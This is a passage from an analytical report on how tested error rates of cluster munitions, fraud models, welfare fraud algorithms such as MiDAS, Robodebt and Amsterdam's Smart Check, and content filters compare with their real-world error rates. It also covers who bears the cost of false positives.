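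Three sites are also a small sample. In Østern's *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities*, the Norwegian defence institute gives a more cautious range of 5% to 10% for southern Lebanon. Even 5% is more than four times the rate in the institute's own tests. The bomblets were not under unusual strain in Lebanon, where the ground was mostly hard, the weather was good and the Israeli gunners were not under fire.

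The Norwegian trial used 9,408 bomblets but tested the self-destruct device, the backup to the striker, only 35 times, because the striker nearly always worked on hard gravel. King and colleagues counted 26 bomblets that the backup set off and nine that had armed but did not explode, so the backup failed in about a quarter of the 35 cases. On soft soil or in thick vegetation, the striker fails more often, so far more bomblets would depend on the backup. In Lebanon, about half of the duds from shells that had opened normally were armed, which means both the striker and the backup had failed in those.

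Some manufacturers and governments preferred to count only armed duds. One figure in circulation for the M85 was a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%. The Norwegian institute tested whether unarmed duds were safe by putting them in cement mixers, a rough imitation of careless handling and transport. It expected none to explode, but 18 of 93 M85s did. The Gator's electronic fuse is quite different, so we can't use this result to estimate how many unarmed Gators would explode, but it is a good reason to test unarmed duds before subtracting them from a field count.

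The M85 did fail less often than the older American bomblets in Lebanon. The mine action centre there thought that about a quarter of all the bomblets had failed. At that rate, the typical bomblet would fail 25 times as often as an M85 with a 1% failure rate, but only two and a half times as often as one with a 10% rate. King and colleagues also doubted that the self-destruct device explained the difference, because the M85 differed in design, age and build quality as well.

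They also objected that the 1% standard ignored quantity. The mine action centre estimated, from Israeli press reports, that about four million bomblets of all types had fallen on southern Lebanon. Even if every type had met the standard, about 40,000 duds would have remained. That figure covers the whole bombardment, and M85s were a small part of it.

### What the M85 study did to the treaty talks

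Governments were negotiating a ban on cluster munitions when the study came out. At a conference of 138 states in Vienna in December 2007, the draft text defined cluster munitions broadly and left blanks for exceptions, so any government that wanted to keep a weapon had to argue for an exception. France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Britain said that accuracy and reliability should determine which weapons were acceptable.

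King presented the findings on the day the conference discussed definitions. The eyewitness account in Disarmament Insight's *Cluster Munitions* (2007) stresses his explanation of how much could go wrong as an M85 armed. Borrie's history of the treaty, *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), concludes that the study "effectively won the burden of proof battle". Britain, Switzerland and Slovakia still argued for bomblets with self-destruct devices in the next round of talks. They lost, and the 2008 convention makes no exception for a low failure rate, but it exempts some munitions with sensors.

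John Borrie wrote both accounts, and Norway, which led the campaign for the treaty, paid for his book and for the M85 study, so there is reason for some caution about how decisive the study was. But Norway also had an interest in keeping cluster shells, which made up 40% of its artillery ammunition, and the study counted against them too.

King and colleagues also argued that nobody could enforce a 1% limit, and Norway's own test supports them. Its M85s would have passed with the weaker charge and failed with the stronger one, so a government could comply by choosing the weaker charge for its test. Any rule that relies on one quoted error rate has this problem, because whoever designs the test can often move the rate above or below the limit without changing the product.

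Norwegian People's Aid re-released the study in September 2025, after Lithuania left the convention, and said that no new cluster munition on the market or in development changes the main conclusions. The charity is a committed opponent of these weapons and offered no new field counts. Even so, a government that believes newer bomblets are better should ask for battlefield counts and for the number of times the tests exercised the backup.

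### A sensor weapon with no measured field rate

The CBU-105 is more like Kaplan's mine because its warheads have sensors. An aircraft drops the bomb, which releases ten canisters, and each canister throws out four warheads that scan for targets such as armoured vehicles. A warhead that detects one explodes above it and fires metal downward. A warhead that finds no target should destroy itself, and if it doesn't, its battery should run out within minutes.

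Common Dreams (2016) quotes the website of the weapon's maker, Textron, which claimed a reliability above 99.6% in combat and in more than 600 operational tests. Truthout's *Meet the US Firm Whose Internationally Banned Cluster Bombs Are Killing Civilians* quotes an information sheet that promised "a clean battlefield". But before a Saudi-led coalition used the weapon in Yemen in 2015, its only known combat use was a small one by American forces in Iraq in 2003, with multiple failures.

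Human Rights Watch investigated at least five attacks in Yemen for *Yemen Cluster Munitions Wounding Civilians* (2016). At two places the investigators obtained photographs of canisters with all four warheads still attached. At one of them, a fort south of Sanaa, a guard also reported at least 20 unexploded warheads. The Saudi military acknowledged using the weapon once, against vehicles.

Human Rights Watch did not measure a failure rate, and couldn't have without knowing how many bombs fell. But the guard's count of 20 duds can be compared with the claimed 1% rate. Each bomb carries 40 warheads, so at 1% it would take about 50 bombs to leave 20 duds on one fort. At roughly $360,000 each, those bombs would cost $18 million. The guard saw about a dozen explosions, and a photographer later saw at least 11 canisters, which could have come from only two bombs. If there were two, the failure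 rate was about 25%. One man's count is weak evidence for 25%, but if he was even roughly right, the failure rate that evening was far above 1%.

The rule for exporting the bomb allowed no more than 1% unexploded ordnance "after arming". Warheads that never leave their canister may never arm, so the most obvious failures in the photographs might not count toward the limit.

Warheads that did explode also hurt civilians. In December 2015, wind carried some of the parachutes from a military port towards a fishing village, where the warheads wounded a woman and two children in their homes. Those warheads would still count as successes in a test for duds, because they exploded.

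### The rule of three

If a tester runs n trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero if the tester was lucky. By the rule of three, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the tester would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

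It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that a device's failure rate is below 1%, about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. At a thousand trials a day, three million trials would take more than eight years.

Even one failure increases the number of trials needed. King and colleagues calculated that showing a rate below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two and 773 with three. Textron's figure of 99.6% reliability over 600 trials implies two or three failures, so if each "test" was a single warhead, the results fall slightly short of showing a rate below 1%. If each test was a whole bomb, there were about 24,000 warheads and the evidence is much stronger, at least for the test conditions.

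The Pentagon's mine test passes this check. With no live mines out of 67,000, the rule gives a failure rate below 0.0045%, so 99.99% fairly described the mines' reliability on the proving ground. Testing another million mines there would have lowered the limit on the failure rate further, but it would not have shown how the mines behave in drifting sand.

The trials also have to be independent. Bomblets from the same shell leave it at the same spin and height and land on the same ground, so a fault in the shell can make many of them fail at once. Norway's 9,408 bomblets came from 192 shells, so the test had only 192 trials for faults that affect a whole shell. Even if no shell had shown such a fault, the test would have shown only that fewer than about 1.6% of shells had one.

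### Learned classifiers in new conditions

A classifier that learns from examples is easy to test on large amounts of data. The developer of a camera mine could run three million video frames through the model without detonating a mine. But at 30 frames a second, that is only about 28 hours of film, and successive frames are nearly identical. If 200 different children appear in the film, the test is closer to 200 independent trials than three million. If the model made no errors, the test would support an error rate below about 1.5%, not one in a million.

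New conditions distort a claimed error rate more than small samples do. Suppose a model misjudges one child in 10,000 in the kinds of scenes its developer tested. Suppose also that 5% of children in the field are in kinds of scenes the developer left out, such as a child in deep snow under a bundle of firewood, and that the model misjudges one in five of them. The overall error rate is then 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1%. That is a hundred times the tested rate, and almost all of the errors come from the untested scenes.

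The best way to check whether a claimed error rate holds in the field is to take test cases from the place where people will use the system, in proportion to how often they occur, and report the results separately for each condition. A buyer who wants a rate below 1% in each of twenty conditions, from dusk to heavy rain, needs about 300 independent, error-free trials per condition, or 6,000 in total. Most developers could easily run that many, but the tests would cover only the conditions that someone thought to list.

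Copies of the same software also share the same errors. A torn ribbon can make one M85 fail while the bomblet beside it works, but every copy of a camera's recognition model will make the same mistake about the same coat in the same light. A change in winter clothing could therefore make a rare error common along a whole front. The maker can correct every copy with one update, if the mines have a link to receive it. But an update can introduce new errors, so clean trials from before it are weak evidence until someone repeats them.

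### Deliberate deception

The rule of three assumes that cases arrive without regard to the system's weak spots, but opponents look for those weak spots and exploit them. Thieves who find a kind of payment that a fraud model lets through will send more payments of that kind, and tank crews who learn that a mine responds to turrets will hide theirs. An error that occurred once in 10,000 test cases can become common within weeks.

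Deception mainly produces false negatives, but it can harm innocent people too. If soldiers start dressing as farmers to get past a camera mine, the army that laid it may lower the threshold so that it fires at more people, including real farmers. Someone could also cause false positives on purpose, for example by imitating fraud on a rival's account until the bank freezes it.

A developer can hire people to attack the system and record how long they take to fool it. This is worth doing because a quick success reveals a weakness before an enemy finds it. A failure shows only that these people didn't fool the system with the time and information they had. However many attacks fail, the 3/n formula can't give the chance that a determined enemy will fail too.

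### Choosing a figure before there is field data

A bank can get a fairly realistic error rate for a new model before relying on it by running it silently on live payments for a few months while the old rule still makes the decisions. Analysts then check a random sample of the payments that the model and the rule would each have stopped or let through. Customers are unaffected during the trial, but thieves also have no chance to adapt to the model. The bank therefore has to measure the error rate again after the switch.

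An army has no equivalent field evidence in peacetime. It can ask whether the replacement would still be the better choice if it erred ten times as often as in tests, as the M85 seems to have done, or a hundred times as often, as the count in Kuwait suggests. Those multiples come from two munitions, so using them is a precaution and not a forecast. Suppose tests show that a camera mine fires at one villager in 2,000. At a hundred times that rate it fires at one in 20, which is still far better than a pressure mine that goes off under all of them. But suppose the camera mine would replace a guard post whose soldiers wrongly shoot one villager in 500. At the tested rate the mine is four times as safe as the guards, but at ten times that rate it is two and a half times as dangerous, so the army shouldn't replace them based on the test alone.

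## Counting the people wrongly flagged by fraud detection

A bank can estimate how many customers a fraud model will inconvenience by multiplying the model's field error rate by the number of honest payments the bank screens, which is nearly all of them. Finding out who those customers are and how a mistake affects each of them takes longer, and sometimes it reverses the choice of tool.

### One million payments

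Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 card payments in a month and thieves make 1,000 of them. The bank's fixed rule catches 60% of fraud and stops 2% of honest payments. A learned model catches 80% of fraud and stops 0.5% of honest payments.

| | Fixed rule | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments caught | 600 | 800 |
| Fraudulent payments missed | 400 | 200 |
| Honest payments stopped | 19,980 | 4,995 |
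| Share of alarms that are wrong | 97% | 86% |

The model is much better, catching 200 more frauds and wrongly flagging 14,985 fewer honest customers. But about six in seven of its alarms are still wrong. Honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so flagging 0.5% of them produces more alarms than catching 80% of the frauds.

The share of a tool's alarms that are wrong is f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + cb), where b is the base rate of fraud, c is the share of fraud the tool catches, and f is the share of honest payments it stops. In the next table, c and f stay fixed for each tool and only b changes.

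| Frauds per million payments | Honest payments the rule stops per fraud caught | Honest payments the model stops per fraud caught | Share of the model's alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 333 | 62 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 33 | 6 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 38% |

The model stops about 5,000 honest payments in every row, but the amount of fraud it catches varies. The rule always stops about five times as many honest payments per fraud caught as the model does, so the rule is not the better tool at any base rate. If the base rate is low enough, using either one can still be a bad idea.

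Whether it does depends on what each error costs. Suppose a fraud costs the bank £300 and a wrongly stopped payment costs £5 in staff time and customer frustration. The model then prevents £240,000 of fraud at a cost of about £25,000, and the rule prevents £180,000 at a cost of about £100,000. Now suppose a wrong stop costs £50, perhaps because many of the customers are abroad with no other card. The model's false alarms then cost about £250,000, slightly more than the fraud it prevents, and the rule's cost about £1 million. The bank would do better to stop nothing, at least until thieves noticed and fraud rose. Banks tend to know the cost of fraud precisely, because they often refund the victim, but to guess the cost of a wrong stop, because the customer bears most of it.

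When neither tool is better on both counts, we can also choose between them by comparing the harm from each kind of mistake. A more cautious model might catch only 50% of the fraud and stop 0.2% of the honest payments. Compared with the rule, it would miss 100 more frauds and stop 17,982 fewer honest payments. Someone should prefer the rule only if they think one missed fraud is worse than about 180 wrong stops, and they can't settle that with more testing.

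### Comparisons of fixed rules and learned models

Published comparisons mostly agree with the invented example, but the one live comparison that gives raw counts also shows how a better tool can be a poor replacement. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a five-month trial of a learned model for detecting customers who abuse a security company's platform, a problem close to payment fraud. The model ran on live data beside the existing rules. Investigators confirmed 23 of the 173 model alerts they reviewed, or 13%, and 71 of the 1,925 rule alerts, or 4%. The model produced about six and a half false alarms for each real case, and the rules produced 26.

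The rules still found three times as many cases as the model. The high-priority rule alerts had missed 19 of the model's 23 cases. If the company had switched off the rules and kept the model at the same setting, it would have gained 19 cases and lost about 67. These results are good evidence for adding the model to the rules but poor evidence for replacing them. The investigators also reviewed different proportions of the two queues, so we can't tell from the counts what share of all abuse each method caught.

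Banks looking for money mules, whose accounts pass on stolen money, may gain more. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), the share of alerts that were correct rose from 61% under rules to over 89% under a learned model. That means fewer than 110 wrong alerts in every 1,000, instead of 390. The paper's explanation is plausible. A mule might move money a little too fast, at slightly odd hours, to a few too many people. A rule that checks one sign at a time needs a limit for each, and the mule may stay under all of them, but the model learns that the combination is unusual.

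A bank could also reach 89% by flagging only the most obvious mules and missing the rest. The paper partly addresses this, reporting that analysts with more time could work through more of the model's alerts with only a marginal drop in the share that were right. But the result doesn't transfer to card payments. Investigators can examine an account's history, while a card payment needs a decision within a second or so, and fraud is usually much rarer among the payments being checked.

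*Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) gives a looser figure that is common in this field, citing the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners for the claim that learned models can cut false positives by up to 50%. "Up to" makes this a best case, and a buyer can't use it without knowing which rules the models replaced. Halving the 19,980 wrong stops in the invented example would leave 9,990, twice as many as the model in that example makes.

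Fraud rules also change over time. According to *SAT-BO* (2025), rules remained the main method in one company's live payment checks because learned models are slower and harder to interpret. Staff usually added a new rule only after a fraud had exposed a gap. A bank that compares a new model with last year's rules, instead of the rules it would have by next year, overstates the model's advantage.

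Machine learning can also write the rules. *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift* (2026) describes work by Vorobyev and Krivitskaya, who generated new rules for a bank from pieces of its experts' old ones, aiming to cut false positives without catching less fraud. A clerk can read such a rule to a customer who complains. For some banks it will be the best available alternative to a learned score, though learned rules also become less accurate over time. The paper itself is about a cautious approval test for these rules, which approves them less often so that fewer fall below a minimum standard when the payments change.

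### Errors that people can't contest

When a bank stops a card payment, it usually texts the customer to confirm the purchase. Suppose each of the 19,980 honest customers flagged by the rule loses ten minutes this way, or 3,330 hours in total. Now suppose the bank uses the model to trigger 30-day account freezes with no appeal. The 4,995 honest customers flagged by the model would lose about 3.6 million hours of access to their accounts. The model would wrongly flag a quarter as many people as the rule but do roughly a thousand times as much harm, at least if we measure harm in hours.

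Welfare fraud detection is often closer to the freeze, since a false positive can take away someone's income or leave them with a debt. In two of the best-documented failures, neither of which involved a learned model, officials automated a crude check and stopped doing the work that used to catch its mistakes.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to decide fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. Bridge Michigan reports that the system's designers meant it to operate without human oversight. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives a total of 53,633 flagged cases and the 93% error rate that made the system notorious. That rate comes from a partial review, in which reviewers looked at 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

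The state's final review was larger, and its result was less extreme but still terrible. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that the period's fraud cases involved 49,910 people. Reviewers examined 62,784 unappealed cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty.

| How the agency decided the case | Cases | Findings reversed | Approximate number reversed |
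|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Findings were reversed about half as often when an investigator had been involved. The computer may have sent investigators a different kind of case, so we can't credit them with the whole difference. But 9,900 wrong findings got past investigators, so an agency that promises staff will check the output may still wrongly flag many people.

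The count also depends on what "wrongly flagged" means. Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but they hadn't tried to cheat. Many of these cases would be true positives in a count of overpayments. But the agency was punishing fraud, which requires intent, and wage records contain little evidence of intent.

The data were also poor. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, the $47 million system often made accusations on incomplete information because of a fault in importing records. In other cases, employers had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that people hadn't earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits.

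Appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. An agency that counted only the appeals it lost would have found at most 4,955 errors, while reviewers found about 44,100 among people who never appealed. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system works, especially where people are poor, frightened or unaware of the accusation.

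Michigan's fund for the penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to balance the state budget. An agency that collects money from false positives has less reason to look for them. In August 2015 the state went back to having trained staff make every fraud determination, and by 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

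Australia's Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, replaced a careful manual procedure. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, describes the change from inside the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, which handles complaints about the government. When tax records suggested that someone on benefits had earned more than they declared, a compliance officer asked for payslips and, if these didn't arrive, usually wrote to the employer. The officer could spread the year's income evenly over the fortnights only after trying "every possible means" of finding out the real figures. The automated system averaged the income of anyone who didn't supply the figures in time.

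The default gave wrong results for people with irregular work. Under invented rules, for example, a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. A woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. Then she loses her job, claims for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. The system spreads her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, which comes to A$500 each, and so treats her as overpaid by A$200 in each fortnight on benefits. She gets a demand for A$2,600 although she owes nothing. People who need benefits for part of a year have very often lost work during that year, so the method was least reliable for many of the people it was applied to.

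When the Ombudsman's office looked at the system in 2017, the department had moved the formula from the end of an investigation to the beginning and had stopped collecting the information that made it safe. The office was satisfied that the formula itself had not changed and that the debts were accurate on the information the department held. Both findings were correct, but they did not address the problem.

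To contest a debt, people had to find payslips from up to six financial years earlier, which nobody had warned them to keep. Some never got the first letter, because they had left the benefit system and the department had an old address. Staff had managed about 20,000 investigations a year, but the automated system sent out about 20,000 letters a week.

The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) reports that the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each, and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. These figures don't give a false positive rate, because they count people from whom the government had no legal basis to demand money, and some of those people did owe something. The government had stopped finding out how much, so nobody can now say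 how accurate the system was.

Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into Robodebt, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt royal commission findings*. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement that included A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the total it had tried to collect.

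The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, publish the rules for experts to examine and, unless the law expressly authorises otherwise, pause collection of a debt while someone disputes it. The pause matters most to people with no savings, because even a successful appeal can come too late to help them pay the rent.

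These measures may not make such systems popular. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly. But appeals are mainly meant to correct mistakes, and they can do that even for people who distrust the system.

### Errors that fall on one group

A lower average error rate can also hide an increase for one group. Suppose that people who recently moved to the country make 5% of the bank's honest payments. The model's training data includes few customers like them, so it wrongly stops 6% of their honest payments and only 0.21% of everyone else's. It still stops about 5,000 honest payments in total, a quarter of what the rule stopped, but the number of newcomers' payments wrongly stopped triples from 999 under the rule to 2,997.

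The errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. If 50,000 customers make 20 payments each and the model wrongly stops 5,000 of those payments at random, about 4,800 honest customers are affected, nearly all of them once or twice. With the same error rate, the model could instead stop ten payments from each of 500 customers, who then couldn't rely on their cards.

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to find out who would be affected by errors in its welfare model, Smart Check. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city visited every applicant's home until 2007. After that, caseworkers read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon people to city hall or turn up unannounced. Investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of these cases.

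Smart Check, which the city began designing in 2019, would have replaced the caseworker's first look and left the investigators in place. The city aimed to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. It projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used an explainable boosting machine, a kind of model that shows how much each feature adds to a score. The 15 features included assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. According to the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, one employee would check whether a flag was justified, another would investigate and a third would decide.

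The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, wanted the city to drop the project. In March 2022 it wrote that an algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. This base-rate argument is reasonable. At 3%, a tool that catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 5% of other applications produces about two false alarms for each fraud it catches. But the same argument applies to caseworkers, and more than half of the investigations they started were already finding nothing.

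To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts investigate those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also examined the caseworkers' record in the same way, which organisations rarely do.

The results depended on the definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, obtained the figures for the first version, shown here as numbers of people.

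| Out of 1,000 people in each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 40% | 33% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 26% | 44% |

The model was much more likely to flag an innocent non-Dutch person than an innocent Dutch person. But among the people it flagged, the Dutch were more often innocent. Both are true because a larger share of the non-Dutch people deserved investigation (the figures imply 60%, against 47% of the Dutch people). Lighthouse Reports notes that when groups differ like this, trying to equalise one measure widens the gap on another. The 60% and 47% are themselves uncertain because they depend on the judgment of past investigators, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

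Amsterdam chose to equalise the number of people wrongly flagged out of everyone in each group, here 137 against 177, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. Leaving nationality out of the features had not prevented these disparities, presumably because other features, such as the number of addresses, differ between groups.

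The city then reweighted the training data. Among people who had deserved investigation, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and it did the opposite among people who had not. The gap by nationality almost disappeared. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which nobody had tried to correct, grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that a model balanced for migrants as a whole could still treat migrant women unfairly. A tester can split people into smaller and smaller groups, but eventually each group has too few people for the test to show anything.

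The caseworkers were biased too, but in the other direction, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. By 2023 the reweighted model looked fairer than the caseworkers and was 20% more accurate in internal tests, so the case for replacing them was strong on paper.

### Why Amsterdam stopped Smart Check

The live pilot ran for about three months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check was supposed to send fewer people to investigators, but it sent more. The share of flagged applicants who warranted investigation was almost the same as when caseworkers did the flagging. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others.

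According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model was "no better than a caseworker" compares the pilot's applicants with earlier ones, and part of any difference in accuracy could come from the applicants.

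The training data explains the increase in investigations. More than half the people in it had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. A model trained on such data will flag too many people when the city uses it on the general public. Lighthouse Reports thought the city could have solved this by raising the threshold.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and it may partly be chance, which is hard to judge without knowing how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten. A 22% difference would then mean 88 women and 72 men wrongly flagged, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged three in ten, a difference of 22% or more would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred.

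In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, admitted that the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating, but he and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city estimated the cost at roughly €500,000, and another €35,000 went to the consultancy Deloitte.

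Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping it also meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human agents. Amsterdam's conduct since then supports their point, because the city promised a report on bias among its staff and has postponed it several times.

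De Zwart thought the idea was wrong, however well the city carried it out, because it uses people's past data to judge what they will do. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and added that her group had always said so. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, was concerned that the money could have bought other things, such as more staff in personal contact with residents.

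The accuracy result was a better reason to stop than the bias emphasized in the public explanation. When investigations increase but the share that are justified stays the same, more innocent people are investigated, whichever group they belong to. A higher threshold might have fixed that, so De Koning's request for another year was reasonable, as long as the extra flags had no consequences for applicants in the meantime.

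### The UK's welfare models

Britain is testing similar tools on a much larger scale. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 19 November 2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is trying out a model that picks which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to review. DWP says, as Amsterdam did, that staff will make all the decisions.

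DWP already uses an older model for Universal Credit advances, which people can request if they can't wait for their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a machine-learning classifier that scores these requests for fraud risk before any money is paid. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, puts the number of requests at almost a million a year in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*. If the model wrongly referred 0.5% of them, the rate in the payments example, nearly 5,000 people a year could have to wait for money they had requested because they couldn't pay their bills. The real rate may be higher or lower.

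Ben Spencer, a member of Parliament, recently asked for the figures needed to count the people wrongly flagged. He wanted to know how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave no rates. The answer could be true of the advances model if staff review each referral before an investigation starts, but the claimant may already be waiting by then.

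According to the reply, benefit fraud stands at 2.2%, down from a peak of 3.0% in the year to 2022. The figure is a share of spending, not of claims, so it can't serve as the base rate for either model.

A February 2024 analysis by DWP, covered in Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred and in the outcomes. At this scale, however, even small disparities can be statistically significant. With 500,000 requests in each of two groups, referral rates of 1.00% and 1.05% would differ significantly, yet the gap would amount to 250 people. Readers need to know the size of each disparity to judge how serious it is. According to Big Brother Watch, DWP went to court to keep some details about the model's data risks secret.

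DWP published a fairness assessment in July 2025 and promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* also quotes Amnesty International's complaint that the department can't test for bias by race or gender because of how it designed its data systems. Amsterdam could test for gender bias because it kept the data, although the model never used it. To show that its model is fair, an agency has to hold sensitive information about people, some of whom will have good reasons not to provide it.

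The most reassuring finding came in August 2026 from the IMA (2026), the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain. After visiting the site and seeing classified material, it was satisfied that the model doesn't use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. But a model can still wrongly flag some nationalities more often when nationality isn't an input. Smart Check didn't use it either, and its first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities. To settle the matter for EU citizens, DWP would have to publish how many of them it referred, how many of those had done nothing wrong and how long they waited for their money, and the same figures for everyone else.

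## Choosing the scope and threshold of a content filter

Amsterdam's welfare model might have done better with a higher threshold. Operators of content filters also have to choose a threshold, as well as a scope, meaning which material the filter examines and what it looks for. Both settings change how many people a filter wrongly blocks, so nobody can say whether a new filter is better than the old one until both are set.

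### How three kinds of filter decide

A keyword list is cheap, and anyone can read it to see why it removed a post, but it matches words regardless of context. In 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains a swear word.

A hash list identifies files by their hashes, short strings that are computed from the files and serve as their fingerprints. A person first decides that a particular image belongs on the list, and the filter then compares the hash of every new file with the listed hashes. Cryptographic hashes match only exact copies. Perceptual hashes also match copies that someone has cropped, resized or altered with an image filter, so their operators have to decide how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. Either way, the filter misses an image until someone has listed a copy of it.

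A learned classifier trains on examples that people have labelled, then scores each new item. Unlike a hash list, it can catch material that nobody has seen before. It can also block a harmless item that resembles the bad examples, and its operator may be unable to explain why.

In this invented example, a forum receives 100,000 public posts each day, 1,000 of them abusive, and a million private messages, 500 of them abusive. The forum currently runs a keyword list on the public posts only.

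| Filter | Where it runs | Abusive items blocked | Lawful items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Public posts | 400 | 2,000 |
| Classifier, threshold 0.9 | Public posts | 700 | 500 |
| Classifier, threshold 0.5 | Public posts | 950 | 5,000 |
| Classifier, threshold 0.9 | Public posts and private messages | 1,050 | 5,550 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier catches more abuse than the keyword list and blocks fewer lawful posts. At 0.5 it catches even more abuse but blocks two and a half times as many lawful posts as the list did. A salesman could truthfully say that the software catches 950 abusive posts where the list caught 400, and that it blocks 500 lawful posts where the list blocked 2,000, but the first result comes from the 0.5 threshold and the second from 0.9, and no single threshold produces both.

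In the last row, the threshold is back at 0.9 and the classifier is as accurate as before, but it blocks eleven times as many lawful items because it now examines eleven times as many. The keyword list never checked private messages, so the 5,050 wrongly blocked messages are a new harm and the 350 abusive messages stopped are a new benefit. The forum has to decide whether the benefit justifies the harm, and the improvement on public posts doesn't help with that decision.

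A fair test holds one kind of error at the old tool's level. The forum can set the threshold so that the classifier blocks as many lawful posts as the list does, 2,000, and then count how much more abuse it catches. The forum should also write the threshold and the scope into the approval, so that anyone who wants to change them later has to make the case again.

### What a word list removed from web text

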